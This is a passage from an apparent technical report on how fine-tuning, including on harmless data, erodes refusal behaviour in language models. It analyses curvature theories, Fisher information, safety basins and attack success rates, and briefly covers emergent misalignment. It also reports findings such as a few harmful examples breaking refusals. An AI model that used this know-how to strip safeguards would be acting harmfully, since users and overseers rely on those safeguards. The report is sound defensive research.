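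These results fit the formula ½‖Δ‖²κ, and measurements of κ, the curvature in the direction of fine-tuning, support it further. κ increased with longer pre-training, but it was lower and rose more slowly under SAM. Higher pre-training learning rates also reduced κ, which could not be inferred from the edge of stability alone because it does not reliably limit ordinary sharpness under Adam. Watts and colleagues took these measurements with one fine-tuning learning rate, one dataset and one model size.

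SAM also helped at larger scale, but less consistently. The team took an OLMo-2 model with one billion weights, pre-trained on 4 trillion tokens, and used SAM only for a final stage of 50 billion tokens, in which the learning rate decays. They measured forgetting as the drop in average score on ten tests of general ability. Compared with the standard recipe, SAM reduced forgetting by 31% and 22% after fine-tuning on two sets of mathematics problems, and by 35% after fine-tuning on Tülu 3. It brought no improvement on MusicPile, a music dataset that had shown some of the largest gains in the small models.

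Rounding the weights to four bits also reduced accuracy 40% less in the SAM model than in the standard model, but about four-fifths of that advantage came from one test of school mathematics. On that test, the standard model's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 21.6%, while the SAM model's fell from 42.5% to 35.2%. On the other nine tests, the two models had similar accuracy after rounding.

### High in pre-training, low in fine-tuning

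The practical advice from this work is to keep the learning rate high in pre-training and low in fine-tuning. These recommendations are consistent because the two rates act on different factors in ½‖Δ‖²κ. A high rate in pre-training lowers κ by keeping the weights out of very sharp regions. The weights move a long way, but they start from random values, so there is nothing to forget. A high rate in fine-tuning increases ‖Δ‖ after the model has already learned a great deal that it could forget. It may also lead to a region that is flatter for the fine-tuning loss, but by then the weights may have moved well away from the values at which the pre-training loss was low.

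Less decay in pre-training gives a weaker base model, and very small steps in fine-tuning can leave the new task poorly learned. Springer and colleagues point out that if the best fine-tuning rate falls quickly as pre-training gets longer, smaller steps can compensate for the model's greater sensitivity. If it barely falls, the developer has to give up some performance on either the new task or the old ones. Rofin and colleagues recommend the smallest fine-tuning rate that doesn't hurt performance on the new task, but they compared models by training loss, so their results don't show how small that is.

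A company or user who fine-tunes someone else's model has no control over its pre-training and can only limit the distance.

### From general abilities to refusals

None of the studies by Springer, Rofin, Watts and their colleagues counted refusals. When they fine-tuned base models on Anthropic-HH, this resembled initial safety training, because the dataset includes conversations in which people chose the more harmless of two answers. The models lost abilities because of that training, whereas this report is concerned with safety lost through later training.

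The formula itself does not carry over automatically. Let S be a loss that scores how well a model refuses harmful requests, and let θ now be its weights after safety training. The same approximation gives

S(θ + Δ) − S(θ) ≈ ∇S(θ)ᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀH_SΔ

where H_S is the Hessian of S. For the pre-training loss, the gradient term was negligible because pre-training is so long. Safety training is much shorter and may stop well before S reaches a minimum, which would leave a sizeable gradient. For small changes the first term would then dominate, and refusals would weaken or strengthen according to the direction of Δ, whatever the curvature. The second term depends on H_S, which can differ greatly from H and which none of these studies measured. Safety training also moves the weights to a new place with its own curvature.

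The closest these studies come to measuring honesty is a test called TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Yano and colleagues ran it after fine-tuning:

| Pre-training schedule | Final learning rate, share of peak | TruthfulQA, 1 billion weights | TruthfulQA, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decay | 100% | 43.4 | 42.5 |
| Warmup-stable-decay | 10% | 41.9 | 40.8 |
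| Warmup-stable-decay | 0% | 40.2 | 39.9 |
| Linear decay | 10% | 42.0 | 41.4 |
| Linear decay | 0% | 41.7 | 40.6 |
| Cosine decay | 10% | 41.0 | 39.9 |
| Cosine decay | 0% | 41.0 | 40.3 |

The models without decay score highest at both sizes, by 1.4 and 1.1 points. In another set of one-billion-weight models, pre-trained on 2 trillion tokens, the lead shrinks to 0.3 points, even though overtraining should matter more there. The test also mixes honesty with knowledge. Because the fine-tuning started from base models, the scores measure how truthful the models were after learning to follow instructions and don't show whether an already honest model would stay honest.

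*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) links long pre-training to the loss of safety more directly. It found that models with more pre-training data revert more readily to their behaviour before safety training, which looks like catastrophic overtraining applied to safety. Its explanation doesn't involve sharpness. The paper treats a model as a compressed version of all its training data and derives that training on a small new dataset worsens the fit to each older dataset in inverse proportion to that older dataset's size. If the pre-training data is a thousand times as large as the safety data, the fit to the safety data worsens about a thousand times as fast as the fit to the pre-training data.

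This derivation assumes the model learned all the datasets together, but in practice it learns them in sequence. The two phenomena also seem to depend on model size in different ways. Ji and colleagues found stronger reversion in larger models, while Springer and colleagues found overtraining in a model with one billion weights but not in one with seven billion. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds that when later fine-tuning reverses earlier training, a model can return to its original behaviour and still assign higher probability to the data from that earlier training. A pull towards the pre-training data does not by itself explain this higher probability.

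Studies that did measure safety after harmless fine-tuning suggest that the content of pre-training matters too. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), fine-tuning on school mathematics nearly quadrupled the attack success rate of models with ordinary pre-training and later safety training. The rate rose only marginally in models whose pre-training had already included safety measures. The simpler explanation for this difference is that the models had learned different things, though curvature could in principle be involved.

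How far fine-tuning moves a model is also a poor predictor of forgetting on its own. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that misalignment rates stayed near their earlier level through about 728 million tokens of harmless fine-tuning, but ten harmful examples were enough to break the refusals of Llama-2. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), where "overtrained" means fine-tuned for too many steps, gives some support to the idea that shorter moves are safer. After 40 steps of fine-tuning on insecure code, a model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, but stopping at step 8 preserved its alignment and its performance on the task. Only 2 of the 12 open models in that study became misaligned consistently, so the same kind of training can damage one model's behaviour and leave another's intact.

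## The view that curvature steers fine-tuning into safety-critical weights

The forgetting formula that Watts and colleagues used multiplies the squared length of the change in the weights by the curvature in the direction of that change. It takes the change as given, so it doesn't explain why training on harmless data should move a model in a direction that matters for refusals. A large model's weights can move in billions of directions, and if only a few of them affect safety, most updates should miss them.

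In February 2026, Max Springer (not the Springer of the overtraining study) and colleagues proposed that fine-tuning can start in a direction that does not affect refusals, but that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss then bends the path towards the weights that refusals depend on. From this they derive that the loss of safety grows with the fourth power of training time. They developed the theory for safety training, and in their experiments they scored answers to harmful requests.

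### Fisher information

Max Springer and colleagues define safety loss as the fall in the average log-probability that a model gives to safe responses. To find out which weights matter for it, they use Fisher information, a matrix that describes how strongly a model's output probabilities react to small changes in its weights:

F = average of s sᵀ, where s = ∇ log p(a | u; θ)

Here u is a prompt, a is a response that the model itself might give, and s lists how much the log-probability of that response changes with each weight. A small change Δ in the weights then costs about

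safety loss ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ

so F takes the place that the Hessian of the pre-training loss had in the forgetting formula. A large eigenvalue of F marks a direction in which a small move changes the model's responses a lot.

Suppose a single weight w determines whether a model refuses, and the log-odds of refusal are 10w. If p is the probability of refusal, the Fisher information of w is 100p(1 − p). That gives 25 for a model that refuses half the time and only 0.99 for one that refuses 99% of the time. The Fisher information is low when the model almost always refuses because a small change in w then barely changes the probability of refusal.

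The quadratic formula has no gradient term because the theory assumes that the safety-trained model already gives exactly the ideal distribution of responses, so no change could make it safer. Max Springer and colleagues also offer a weaker assumption, but it still implies that the gradient of the safety loss is zero at the start. Real models don't quite fit this. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, answered 6.2% of harmful prompts, and that training on 256 further safety examples reduced this to zero. The gradient was therefore not yet zero, and refusals could weaken even without any effect from curvature.

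### Three conditions and a fourth power

If fine-tuning updates pointed in random directions, they would do little damage. A random step in a model with a billion weights puts, on average, only a hundred-millionth of its squared length into any ten chosen directions. Fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals far more than random steps would, so the updates can't be random with respect to safety. The theory describes one way that updates might start out harmless and become harmful.

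Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights θ₀, and H the Hessian of that same loss. Let P be the projection onto the d directions with the largest Fisher eigenvalues, which means that Pg is the part of g lying in those directions. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts, which one can call concentration, initial orthogonality and coupling:

| Part | Formal requirement | Meaning |
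|---|---|---|
| Concentration | The d-th eigenvalue of F is at least λ, and all the smaller ones add up to at most ε | Safety depends on a few sharp directions |
| Initial orthogonality | ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε | The first updates almost miss those directions |
| Coupling | ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ | The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns later updates towards them |

The product Hg is an acceleration. The theory treats training as gradient flow, a continuous movement in which the weights change at the rate −g. As the weights move, the gradient itself changes at the rate H times their velocity, or −Hg, so the velocity changes at the rate Hg. As with any moving body, the position after a short time t is

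θ(t) − θ₀ ≈ −tg + ½t²Hg

The −tg term almost misses the sensitive directions, by initial orthogonality. The ½t²Hg term does not, by coupling. Weighted by the sharpness of safety, the drift into the sensitive directions is therefore about ½γt², and since the safety loss is half the square of that drift, it comes to

½(½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8

Max Springer and colleagues also consider the case where the gradient points partly into the sensitive directions from the start. Drift then grows in proportion to t and safety loss in proportion to t². They regard this case as more trivial and typical of training that directly modifies safety behaviour. Whether harmless fine-tuning also fits this case is an empirical question, and the answer determines how much of the safety loss curvature is needed to explain.

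The February paper calls fragile alignment "an intrinsic geometric property of gradient descent", but the theorem doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning meets the three conditions. A more cautious summary by Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (June 2026), which shares several authors with the February paper, presents these conditions as sufficient for degradation.

### The theory with two weights

A model with two weights, x and y, illustrates the mechanism. Its fine-tuning loss is −x + cxy, its safety loss is ½λy², and training starts at x = y = 0. The fine-tuning gradient is (−1 + cy, cx), which equals (−1, 0) at the start. Training therefore first increases x, which seems harmless because the safety loss depends only on y.

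As x grows, however, the second component cx is no longer zero, and it pushes y down. To a good approximation x ≈ t, so y falls at the rate ct and

y ≈ −½ct²

safety loss ≈ ½λ(½ct²)² = λc²t⁴/8

With λ = 100 and c = 0.1, the safety loss rises sixteenfold, from 0.125 at t = 1 to 2 at t = 2. A developer who compared the two gradients at the start would have found no conflict.

The fine-tuning loss in this example has no minimum, so the push on y never stops growing. Real training slows down as the model fits its data. Adding ½x² + ½y² to the loss gives it a minimum and leaves the initial gradient and the coupling as they were:

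| Time t | Fourth-power formula | Safety loss when the fine-tuning loss has a minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.42 |
| End of training | no limit | 0.51 |

The formula is accurate to within 3% up to t = 4 for the original loss, but for the loss with a minimum it gives about twice the true value by t = 0.5. In that second case, doubling the time from 1 to 2 multiplies the safety loss by five, not the sixteen that the formula predicts, and in the end the damage depends only on where the minimum lies. The fourth power describes the beginning of training and can't be extrapolated to a whole run.

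### Gaps in the law

Max Springer and colleagues state the law as a lower bound proportional to λγ²t⁴, which counts λ twice. Their γ already contains the Fisher matrix, as the formal requirement for coupling shows, and equals c√λ in the example. The correct expression, γ²t⁴/8, therefore equals λc²t⁴/8, as calculated above, so doubling λ doubles the safety loss. Under the stated law, doubling λ would quadruple the loss. The proof in the paper's appendix ends with γ²t⁴, without the extra λ, so the error is in the statement of the law and does not affect the fourth-power dependence on t.

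The law also can't hold from the start. A small initial overlap ε contributes a drift of about εt, which for small t is larger than the ½γt² drift from bending and may point the other way. The fourth power can appear only after the drift from bending exceeds the drift from the overlap and before higher-order terms dominate. If the overlap isn't tiny, there may be no such period.

The quadratic formula for safety loss leaves a more serious gap. Its error can grow with the cube of the distance moved, which is at first proportional to t, so the error can be of order t³. For small t, that is larger than t⁴, so the lower bound doesn't follow. For example, suppose the safety loss is ½λ(y + ½cx²)² instead of ½λy². The Fisher matrix at the start is unchanged, and the three conditions still hold exactly as before. But the safety loss is now lowest along the curve y = −½cx², which is almost exactly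 the path that training takes. At t = 2 the safety loss is about 0.0002 instead of 2.

In this second example, the sensitive direction turns as the weights move. Max Springer and colleagues treat this turning as a minor correction in their main text, but their appendix adds that the coupling must outweigh it. Here the coupling and the turning are equally strong and cancel. It is unclear how much the sensitive directions turn in real models. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuned models keep much of the shape of their loss on harmful content, which would suggest that the turning is modest.

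The turning matters for one family of defences, which remove from each update the part that lies in safety-sensitive directions. Max Springer and colleagues argue that these defences fail unless they track how the directions change. In the original example, removing the y component at every step would keep the safety loss at zero, so coupling alone defeats only a developer who checks just once, at the start. In the second example, the same defence holds y at zero but lets the safety loss reach 2 at t = 2, which is far worse than no defence. The case against fixed projections therefore depends more on how the sensitive directions move, which the main theorem leaves out, than on the curvature of the fine-tuning loss.

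### Training without a step size

Gradient flow has no learning rate. Its time t is equivalent to the learning rate η multiplied by the number of steps, so 1,000 steps at 10⁻⁵ and 500 steps at 2 × 10⁻⁵ both give t = 0.01. The flow can't overshoot, so it has no sharpness limit of 2/η, no edge of stability and no catapult. Here curvature damages safety training by changing the direction of smooth movement, whereas in a catapult it does so by making the steps unstable.

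The theory therefore cannot explain Rofin and colleagues' finding that a higher learning rate causes more forgetting even at the same fine-tuning loss. It may still describe the forgetting that remains when the learning rate is low. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that as the fine-tuning rate falls, the number of steps needed to reach a given loss rises in inverse proportion, and further cuts bring less and less benefit. The researchers interpret this as training converging to a flow. Their measurements concern general forgetting, but suggest that some forgetting would remain even with infinitely small steps, and this is the part a gradient-flow theory might explain.

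At ordinary rates, the step size may also affect the direction in which training moves. In *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) analyse how closely stochastic gradients line up with the sharpest directions of the training loss. This alignment tends to fall at first, then rises and stays high, and they relate these phases to the step size. But the sharpest directions of a fine-tuning loss need not be the ones refusals depend on, so a change in this alignment doesn't translate directly into more or less safety.

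Fine-tuning also usually uses Adam, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight. An update that starts out orthogonal to the sensitive directions under plain gradient descent may overlap with them after this rescaling, and the acceleration changes too. To apply the three conditions to a real run, one would have to restate them for Adam's updates.

### What the experiments tested

Max Springer and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment. To test whether curvature is concentrated in a few directions, they took 100 safe completions from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and computed the gradient of each completion's log-probability, one weight matrix at a time. They compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers by random projection and calculated the eigenvalues of the resulting Fisher matrix. In every layer, the eigenvalues fell steeply after the first few.

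This support is weaker than it looks, because a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, whatever the data. Only the steepness of the decline within those 100 is informative, and judging it requires the same measurement for some other ability.

For the other experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, two small instruction-following models, on seven datasets, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. Three datasets were harmless: SamSum, which teaches the summarizing of conversations, 100 random examples from Alpaca, and 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Another set consisted of 100 Alpaca examples chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful training data. Two sets contained bad advice on money or medicine, and the last, Pure Bad, had 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from Google, then scored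 each model's answers to the 520 harmful requests in the AdvBench collection from 1 (harmless) to 5. The averages were:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | LLaMA-3.2-3B, full | LLaMA-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SamSum | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, random | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
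| Alpaca, selected | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Bad financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Pure Bad | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

The paper concludes from these results that all fine-tuning increases harmfulness and that degradation is unavoidable. However, in two of the 28 runs, both using LoRA on harmless data, LLaMA was no more harmful than before. The strangest results came from the mathematics problems, which made Qwen about as harmful as the deliberately selected Alpaca examples did but had little or no effect on LLaMA.

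The fine-tuning settings may account for some of this. Qwen's learning rate was 10⁻⁴. LLaMA's was half that, which is still 2.5 times the rate in the official Llama-2 recipe that Qi and colleagues followed. Guo and colleagues cite work that attributes much of the loss of safety to such aggressive settings.

### The overlap score

To link these harmfulness scores to geometry, Max Springer and colleagues computed an overlap score for each fine-tuned model:

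overlap score = ΔWᵀ F ΔW

where ΔW is the total change in a weight matrix, written out as one long list and compressed in the same way as the gradients. Apart from the factor of one half, this is the quadratic formula for safety loss, so a high score means that the weights moved a long way in directions to which safe answers are sensitive.

After full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones. The two sets of bad advice scored similarly to Pure Bad, and the three harmless sets scored much lower. But the selected Alpaca examples didn't stand out clearly from the harmless sets, although full fine-tuning on them had taken LLaMA to 3.70. The researchers suspect this was due to noise from the random projection or the diversity of Alpaca.

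With LoRA, the score showed no clear relation to harmfulness. One suggested explanation is that LoRA introduces strong new directions into the weight matrices, which would make a Fisher matrix computed before fine-tuning a poor guide. Another is that LoRA makes coupling more important, so a score based on the original sensitive directions misses too much. Neither explanation has been tested. The failure matters in practice because many people fine-tune with LoRA.

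Even where the score works, it can't distinguish the theory from simpler ones. It grows with the square of the distance that the weights move, so data that merely produce larger updates score higher. Calculating it also requires the final change in the weights, so a developer could use it to flag a fine-tuned model before testing its answers, but not to judge a dataset before training on it. Most importantly, the score depends on where the weights end up and not on the path they took. A model whose weights moved in the sensitive directions from the start could have the same score as one whose weights curved into them later.

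Max Springer and colleagues did not measure the coupling γ or test whether the safety loss grows as the fourth power of training time. They say the necessary curvature calculation would take too much computation, but the theory requires only the product Hg, not the whole Hessian. One can estimate Hg by computing the fine-tuning gradient at the starting weights and again a short distance along g, then dividing the difference by that distance. The fourth power would be even easier to check, at least in principle, by saving the model every few steps and seeing whether the safety loss grows about sixteenfold or fourfold when the training time doubles. With 100 examples and the small batches used here, a single pass takes only about 25 steps, so this test would need a lower learning rate and more frequent measurements.

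### Is safety unusually sharp?

Guo and colleagues made the comparison missing from the first Fisher experiment. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they computed Fisher matrices for 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals and for 100 science questions paired with correct answers. The largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 eigenvalues for refusals and 27% for science. The gap was wider near the output, with 72% for refusals and 22% for science in the second-to-last layer. The difference was small when they counted every direction above a certain threshold, with refusals depending on 8 directions and science on 11.

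*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also found concentrated curvature. It studied emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly, and identified a small set of weight directions associated with a misaligned persona. The total curvature along these directions was 6.9 times that of a matched random set, and it was spread over about half as many effective directions. A behavioural loss grew as distance to the power 2.00 along both the persona directions and random ones, which agrees with the assumption that loss is quadratic in drift. This result does not test how drift grows with time, which accounts for the other two powers in the fourth-power law.

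Curvature can be concentrated without being high. When Guo and colleagues gave the Llama model further safety training on about 10,000 examples, its largest safety eigenvalues fell by a factor of roughly 100 in most layers. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples still raised its attack success rate from 0% to 59.6%, compared with a rise from 6.2% to 75.4% without the extra safety training. The model should have become far more robust than this if these eigenvalues set the scale of the damage. A model given 256 extra safety examples did even worse, ending at 85.7%.

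Fine-tuning then made the last layer sharper again. In one of its weight matrices, the largest eigenvalue grew 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science. Guo and colleagues conclude that harmless fine-tuning creates new sharpness in the part of the model that turns recognition of a harmful request into a refusal.

They measured Fisher information using gradients for fixed refusals instead of responses drawn from the model. In the one-weight example, using fixed refusals changes the formula from 100p(1 − p) to 100(1 − p)², which is 0.01 when the model refuses with 99% probability and 25 when it refuses half the time. The measure therefore falls when a model learns to refuse and rises when it stops. Some of the flattening after safety training and the sharpening after fine-tuning may simply reflect how likely refusals were. The comparison with science questions doesn't rule this out,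 because accuracy on them fell much less.

Other researchers doubt that safety has directions of its own. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) argues that it does not, and *SafeTune* (2026), which describes a software library for repairing fine-tuned models, cites a finding that updates for safety and for capability are not linearly separable. Safety could still depend on only a few directions, as the theory requires, even if other abilities use them too. The assumption that fine-tuning starts out orthogonal to those directions is harder to defend, because if useful abilities depend on the same directions as refusals, training on a useful task would probably push along them from the first step.

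### Straight or curved drift

If fine-tuning curves into the dangerous directions, drift along them should start slowly and speed up. If drift is proportional to t², the first half of a run would contribute only a quarter of the total. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tracked something close to this drift in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) while training Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly. They first fine-tuned separate copies on harmful answers and took the resulting change in the weights as a "danger direction". At each step of the harmless run, they measured how far the model had moved along that direction.

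Drift was fastest at the beginning. While it rose from 0 to about 6, a safety score based on the model's answers fell only from 5 to 4. Later, as drift slowed, the score dropped below 1. So the late, steep loss of safety resembles the theory's curve, but the drift does not. Movement along the danger direction looks like the straight, first-order case, and safety seems to fall late because the model can drift a moderate amount before its answers become much less safe.

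These measurements don't show the predicted acceleration, and they are the only ones here that track both safety and movement through the weights over time. They aren't decisive, because a danger direction obtained by harmful training is not the same as a sharp direction of the Fisher matrix, and drift could have accelerated along other directions. Learning rate decay would also slow the drift late in a run.

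Experiments with selected data fit the theory somewhat better. If direct conflict between gradients caused the damage, harmless examples with little conflict should leave refusals intact. Guo and colleagues selected 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least similar to those of harmful training, and compared them with 100 random ones:

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Least conflict, first method | Least conflict, second method | Random examples |
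|---|---|---|---|
| No extra safety training | 52.7% | 66.7% | 76.2% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 54.2% | 61.8% | 83.0% |
| About 10,000 extra safety examples | 54.6% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

The figures are attack success rates after fine-tuning. Choosing examples with little gradient conflict lowered the rate in five of the six comparisons, but it stayed above 50% in all six. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence against gradient conflict as the main cause. The same result would also be expected if fine-tuning starts in a harmless direction and later curves towards a harmful one.

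But the least conflicting examples in Alpaca may still conflict, and similarity to harmful training only approximates overlap with the sensitive directions. First-order effects can also spread widely. *Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues) derives a lower bound on the side effects of fine-tuning from the overlap between the gradients of different outputs. If two answers depend on some of the same weights, a small update that raises the probability of one also changes the probability of the other. This account does not rely on acceleration and predicts unwanted changes from the first step.

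### Curvature within a step and along a path

To see directly whether curvature causes forgetting, one can split each training step's effect on an old loss into a gradient term and a curvature term. The gradient term is positive when the update points uphill on the old loss. The curvature term measures the damage from the old loss's curvature, which can occur even when the gradients of the old and new losses don't conflict. Both terms affect relative critical sharpness, a measure from *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) based on the smallest step size at which an update for one loss raises another.

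*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* (ICML 2026) trained Pythia-70M, a small research model, on mixtures of pre-training text and narrower fine-tuning data, then on pre-training text alone. It applied this split to each change in the fine-tuning loss during the second stage. The second-order term mattered more when the mixture had contained a larger share of fine-tuning data, and curvature in the direction of the second-stage updates rose steadily with that share.

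As with the loss of safety training, the model learns a behaviour late and then loses it through further training on other data. The researchers didn't test refusals, and their model is far too small to hold a useful conversation. But their results show that curvature can erase recently learned behaviour without any conflict between gradients, and they present this as support for theories of curvature-driven forgetting.

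The Pythia result supports a different mechanism from the one Max Springer and colleagues describe. In the Pythia study, the relevant curvature is that of the old loss, and the damage arises because a step of finite length crosses a steeply curved valley. The forgetting formula of Watts and colleagues describes the same situation. Its second-order term is proportional to η² for each step, so halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps halves the term's total. In gradient flow, where steps are infinitely small, the total is zero. In the steering theory, the curvature of the new loss matters too, because it changes the direction of later steps.

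Steering would instead show up in the first-order term. In the two-weight example, the gradients don't conflict at the start. Once y is nonzero, the safety loss has a slope of λy in y, while fine-tuning keeps pushing y further from zero. The conflict grows as t³, and its integral over time gives the whole fourth-power loss.

*A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) split individual training steps in the same way for Pythia and Qwen models, but measured general forgetting. In two Pythia cases where the old loss rose sharply, higher-order terms made up about 50% and 30% of the increase, mainly because of curvature along the part of the update that Adam carries over from earlier gradients. In a larger sample of natural text, however, first-order terms dominated most of the large increases. This is evidence against curvature within each step as a general explanation of forgetting, but it leaves open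 whether the gradient conflict was there from the start or grew as the training path bent. Distinguishing these possibilities for safety training would require tracking the overlap between the fine-tuning gradient and the gradient of a refusal loss from the first step, to see whether it starts near zero.

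## The view that safety holds in a region that gentle training does not leave

In both curvature explanations, damage starts as soon as the weights move and then grows smoothly. Another view is that refusals survive small weight changes almost intact but fail abruptly beyond a certain distance. Its supporters call the region where refusals survive a safety basin. On this view, harmless data do most of their damage when a developer trains with steps large enough to move the weights out of the basin, and gentler training could teach the same task without leaving it.

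Experiments that add noise to a model's weights help show whether such a region exists, and experiments that vary the training settings help show whether gentle training stays inside it. Most of these experiments test refusals directly.

### Refusals under random noise

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, introduced the idea. They took four open chat models with seven or eight billion weights (versions of Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) and moved each one along a random direction d:

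θ(α) = θ + αd

They scaled d so that its norm in each layer matched the norm of that layer's weights. At α = 0.1, each layer's weights therefore change by a tenth of their norm. They tested the altered model at 20 values of α between −0.5 and 0.5, giving it 80 harmful requests from AdvBench at each value and counting every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack.

Near α = 0, all four models refused about as reliably as before. Farther from 0, the attack success rate jumped, and the team compares the change to a step function. The sampled points were about 0.05 apart, so a rise spread over a few hundredths would also look like a step. The same shape appeared when a classifier judged the answers and when the team used a different set of harmful requests. The 13-billion-weight version of Llama-2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion-weight version.

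Along one random direction, Llama-2 refused a request for a guide to making viruses at α = 0.25 but complied in fluent English at α = −0.25, so the edge of the safe region can be nearer on one side than on the other. At α = ±0.5 the model produced gibberish. The phrase test counts gibberish as a successful attack, so the successes at the outermost points come from a broken model rather than a compliant one. But the model stayed fluent until |α| reached about 0.4, so there is a band where it was both fluent and unsafe.

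Peng and colleagues condense such curves into a score called VISAGE. If A(α) is the attack success rate in per cent, then

VISAGE = average of 100 − A(α), over the points where A(α) < 100

with α spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. They use the mean of three random directions, which came close to the mean of eight. A model with a higher score should keep more of its refusals after fine-tuning.

Suppose one model refuses everything up to a distance of 0.1 and nothing beyond it, and another does the same up to 0.3. Read literally, the formula gives both models a score of 100, because the condition A(α) < 100 excludes every point beyond those distances. Without the condition, they would score 20 and 60. VISAGE therefore mainly measures how deep a basin is, as the team acknowledges, although the basin's width should matter more to someone about to fine-tune the model.

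There is little evidence that the score predicts anything. Llama-2 scored 85 and Vicuna 73. After training on ten harmful examples, Llama-2 answered 85.2% of the 520 requests in AdvBench and Vicuna answered 89.2%. After 100 examples, the figures were 95.4% and 96.7%. The model with the higher score answered fewer requests both times, but there are only two models and the gaps are at most four points. The training data were also harmful, so this test doesn't cover harmless fine-tuning. The score also depends on the system prompt. Removing the prompt from one version of Mistral lowered its score from 74 to 21 without any change to the weights.

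For Llama-2, the team also plotted the weights after each epoch of training on 100 harmful examples. The model moved farther from its starting point with each epoch until it left the basin. When the data also included 100 safe examples, the model stayed in the basin and kept refusing harmful requests.

### A flat floor with a cliff at its edge

Sharpness describes curvature at a single point, so it can't give warning of a cliff some distance away. Suppose that after the weights of one model have moved a distance x in some direction, the share of harmful requests it answers is

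f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(20(1 − x)))

For another model, suppose the share follows a simple bowl, 0.1x². The two compare as follows:

| Distance x | Requests answered, cliff | Requests answered, bowl |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000002% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.005% | 2.5% |
| 0.8 | 1.8% | 6.4% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1.2 | 98% | 14% |

At the start, the cliff model's curvature is about 8 × 10⁻⁷ and the bowl model's is 0.2, roughly 240,000 times as large. A developer who preferred low sharpness would choose the cliff model and lose nearly all its refusals by x = 1.2. A quadratic approximation at the starting point predicts that the cliff model answers fewer than one request in a million at x = 1, but it answers half. The quadratic formulas for forgetting and safety loss would fail here in the same way.

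Yet this cliff can appear even when the weights and probabilities change gradually. The log-odds of a refusal are 20(1 − x), so they fall in a straight line from 20 to zero at the edge, x = 1. The floor is flat because the model almost always refuses there, which is also why the Fisher information was low in the earlier one-weight example. A model that starts out very confident in its refusals can lose confidence steadily for a long time before its answers change. Sharpness wouldn't show this decline, but the log-odds would. In a real model the line may bend, but a developer could still track the log-odds during fine-tuning.

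Measurements on real models also suggest that the scoring method produces much of the cliff. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found a smooth curve when they scored Qwen2.5-7B by the likelihood it assigned to fixed answers, but a basin when they let the model write its own answers and marked each one pass or fail.

Peng and colleagues found that noise changed a model's scores in algebra, history and foreign policy only gradually, and inferred that basins are unique to safety. Chen and colleagues attribute the gradual change to likelihood scoring. With pass-or-fail scoring, they found basins for general knowledge, mathematics and coding as well, which weakens that inference.

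They argue that a basin is still more than a threshold effect. When they added noise to Qwen and asked for help hacking a government database, the wording of the answers changed, but all nine noisy copies refused. This is weak evidence, because the refusals printed in the paper all open with the same apology and the words "I can't assist with". If the first few words in effect determine whether a model refuses or complies, noise could change the rest of the answer while the choice to refuse stayed just above its threshold.

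### Random directions and dangerous ones

Larger models tend to have larger basins. Chen and colleagues compared six Qwen2.5 models and found hardly any basin at half a billion weights, a clear one at 7 billion, and one nearly twice as wide at 32 billion. They infer that larger models lose less in fine-tuning. They also saw the basin of a small GPT-2 model widen throughout pre-training. This is hard to reconcile with Springer and colleagues' finding that noise of a fixed size does more damage after longer pre-training.

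All these widths are measured along random directions. The team also used gradient steps to search for the most damaging direction, the one in which a move of a given length lowered a model's scores the most. Along that direction, every ability they tested, including refusal, had already collapsed at the smallest distance they plotted.

A linear model explains how both results can be true. Let g be the gradient of the log-odds of refusal with respect to the weights. A move of length r directly opposite to g lowers the log-odds by r‖g‖. A random move of the same length is almost perpendicular to g and typically changes the log-odds by r‖g‖/√n, where n is the number of weights. For seven billion weights, √n is about 84,000. A basin with a radius of 251 in random directions can therefore have a radius of only 0.003 in the worst direction.

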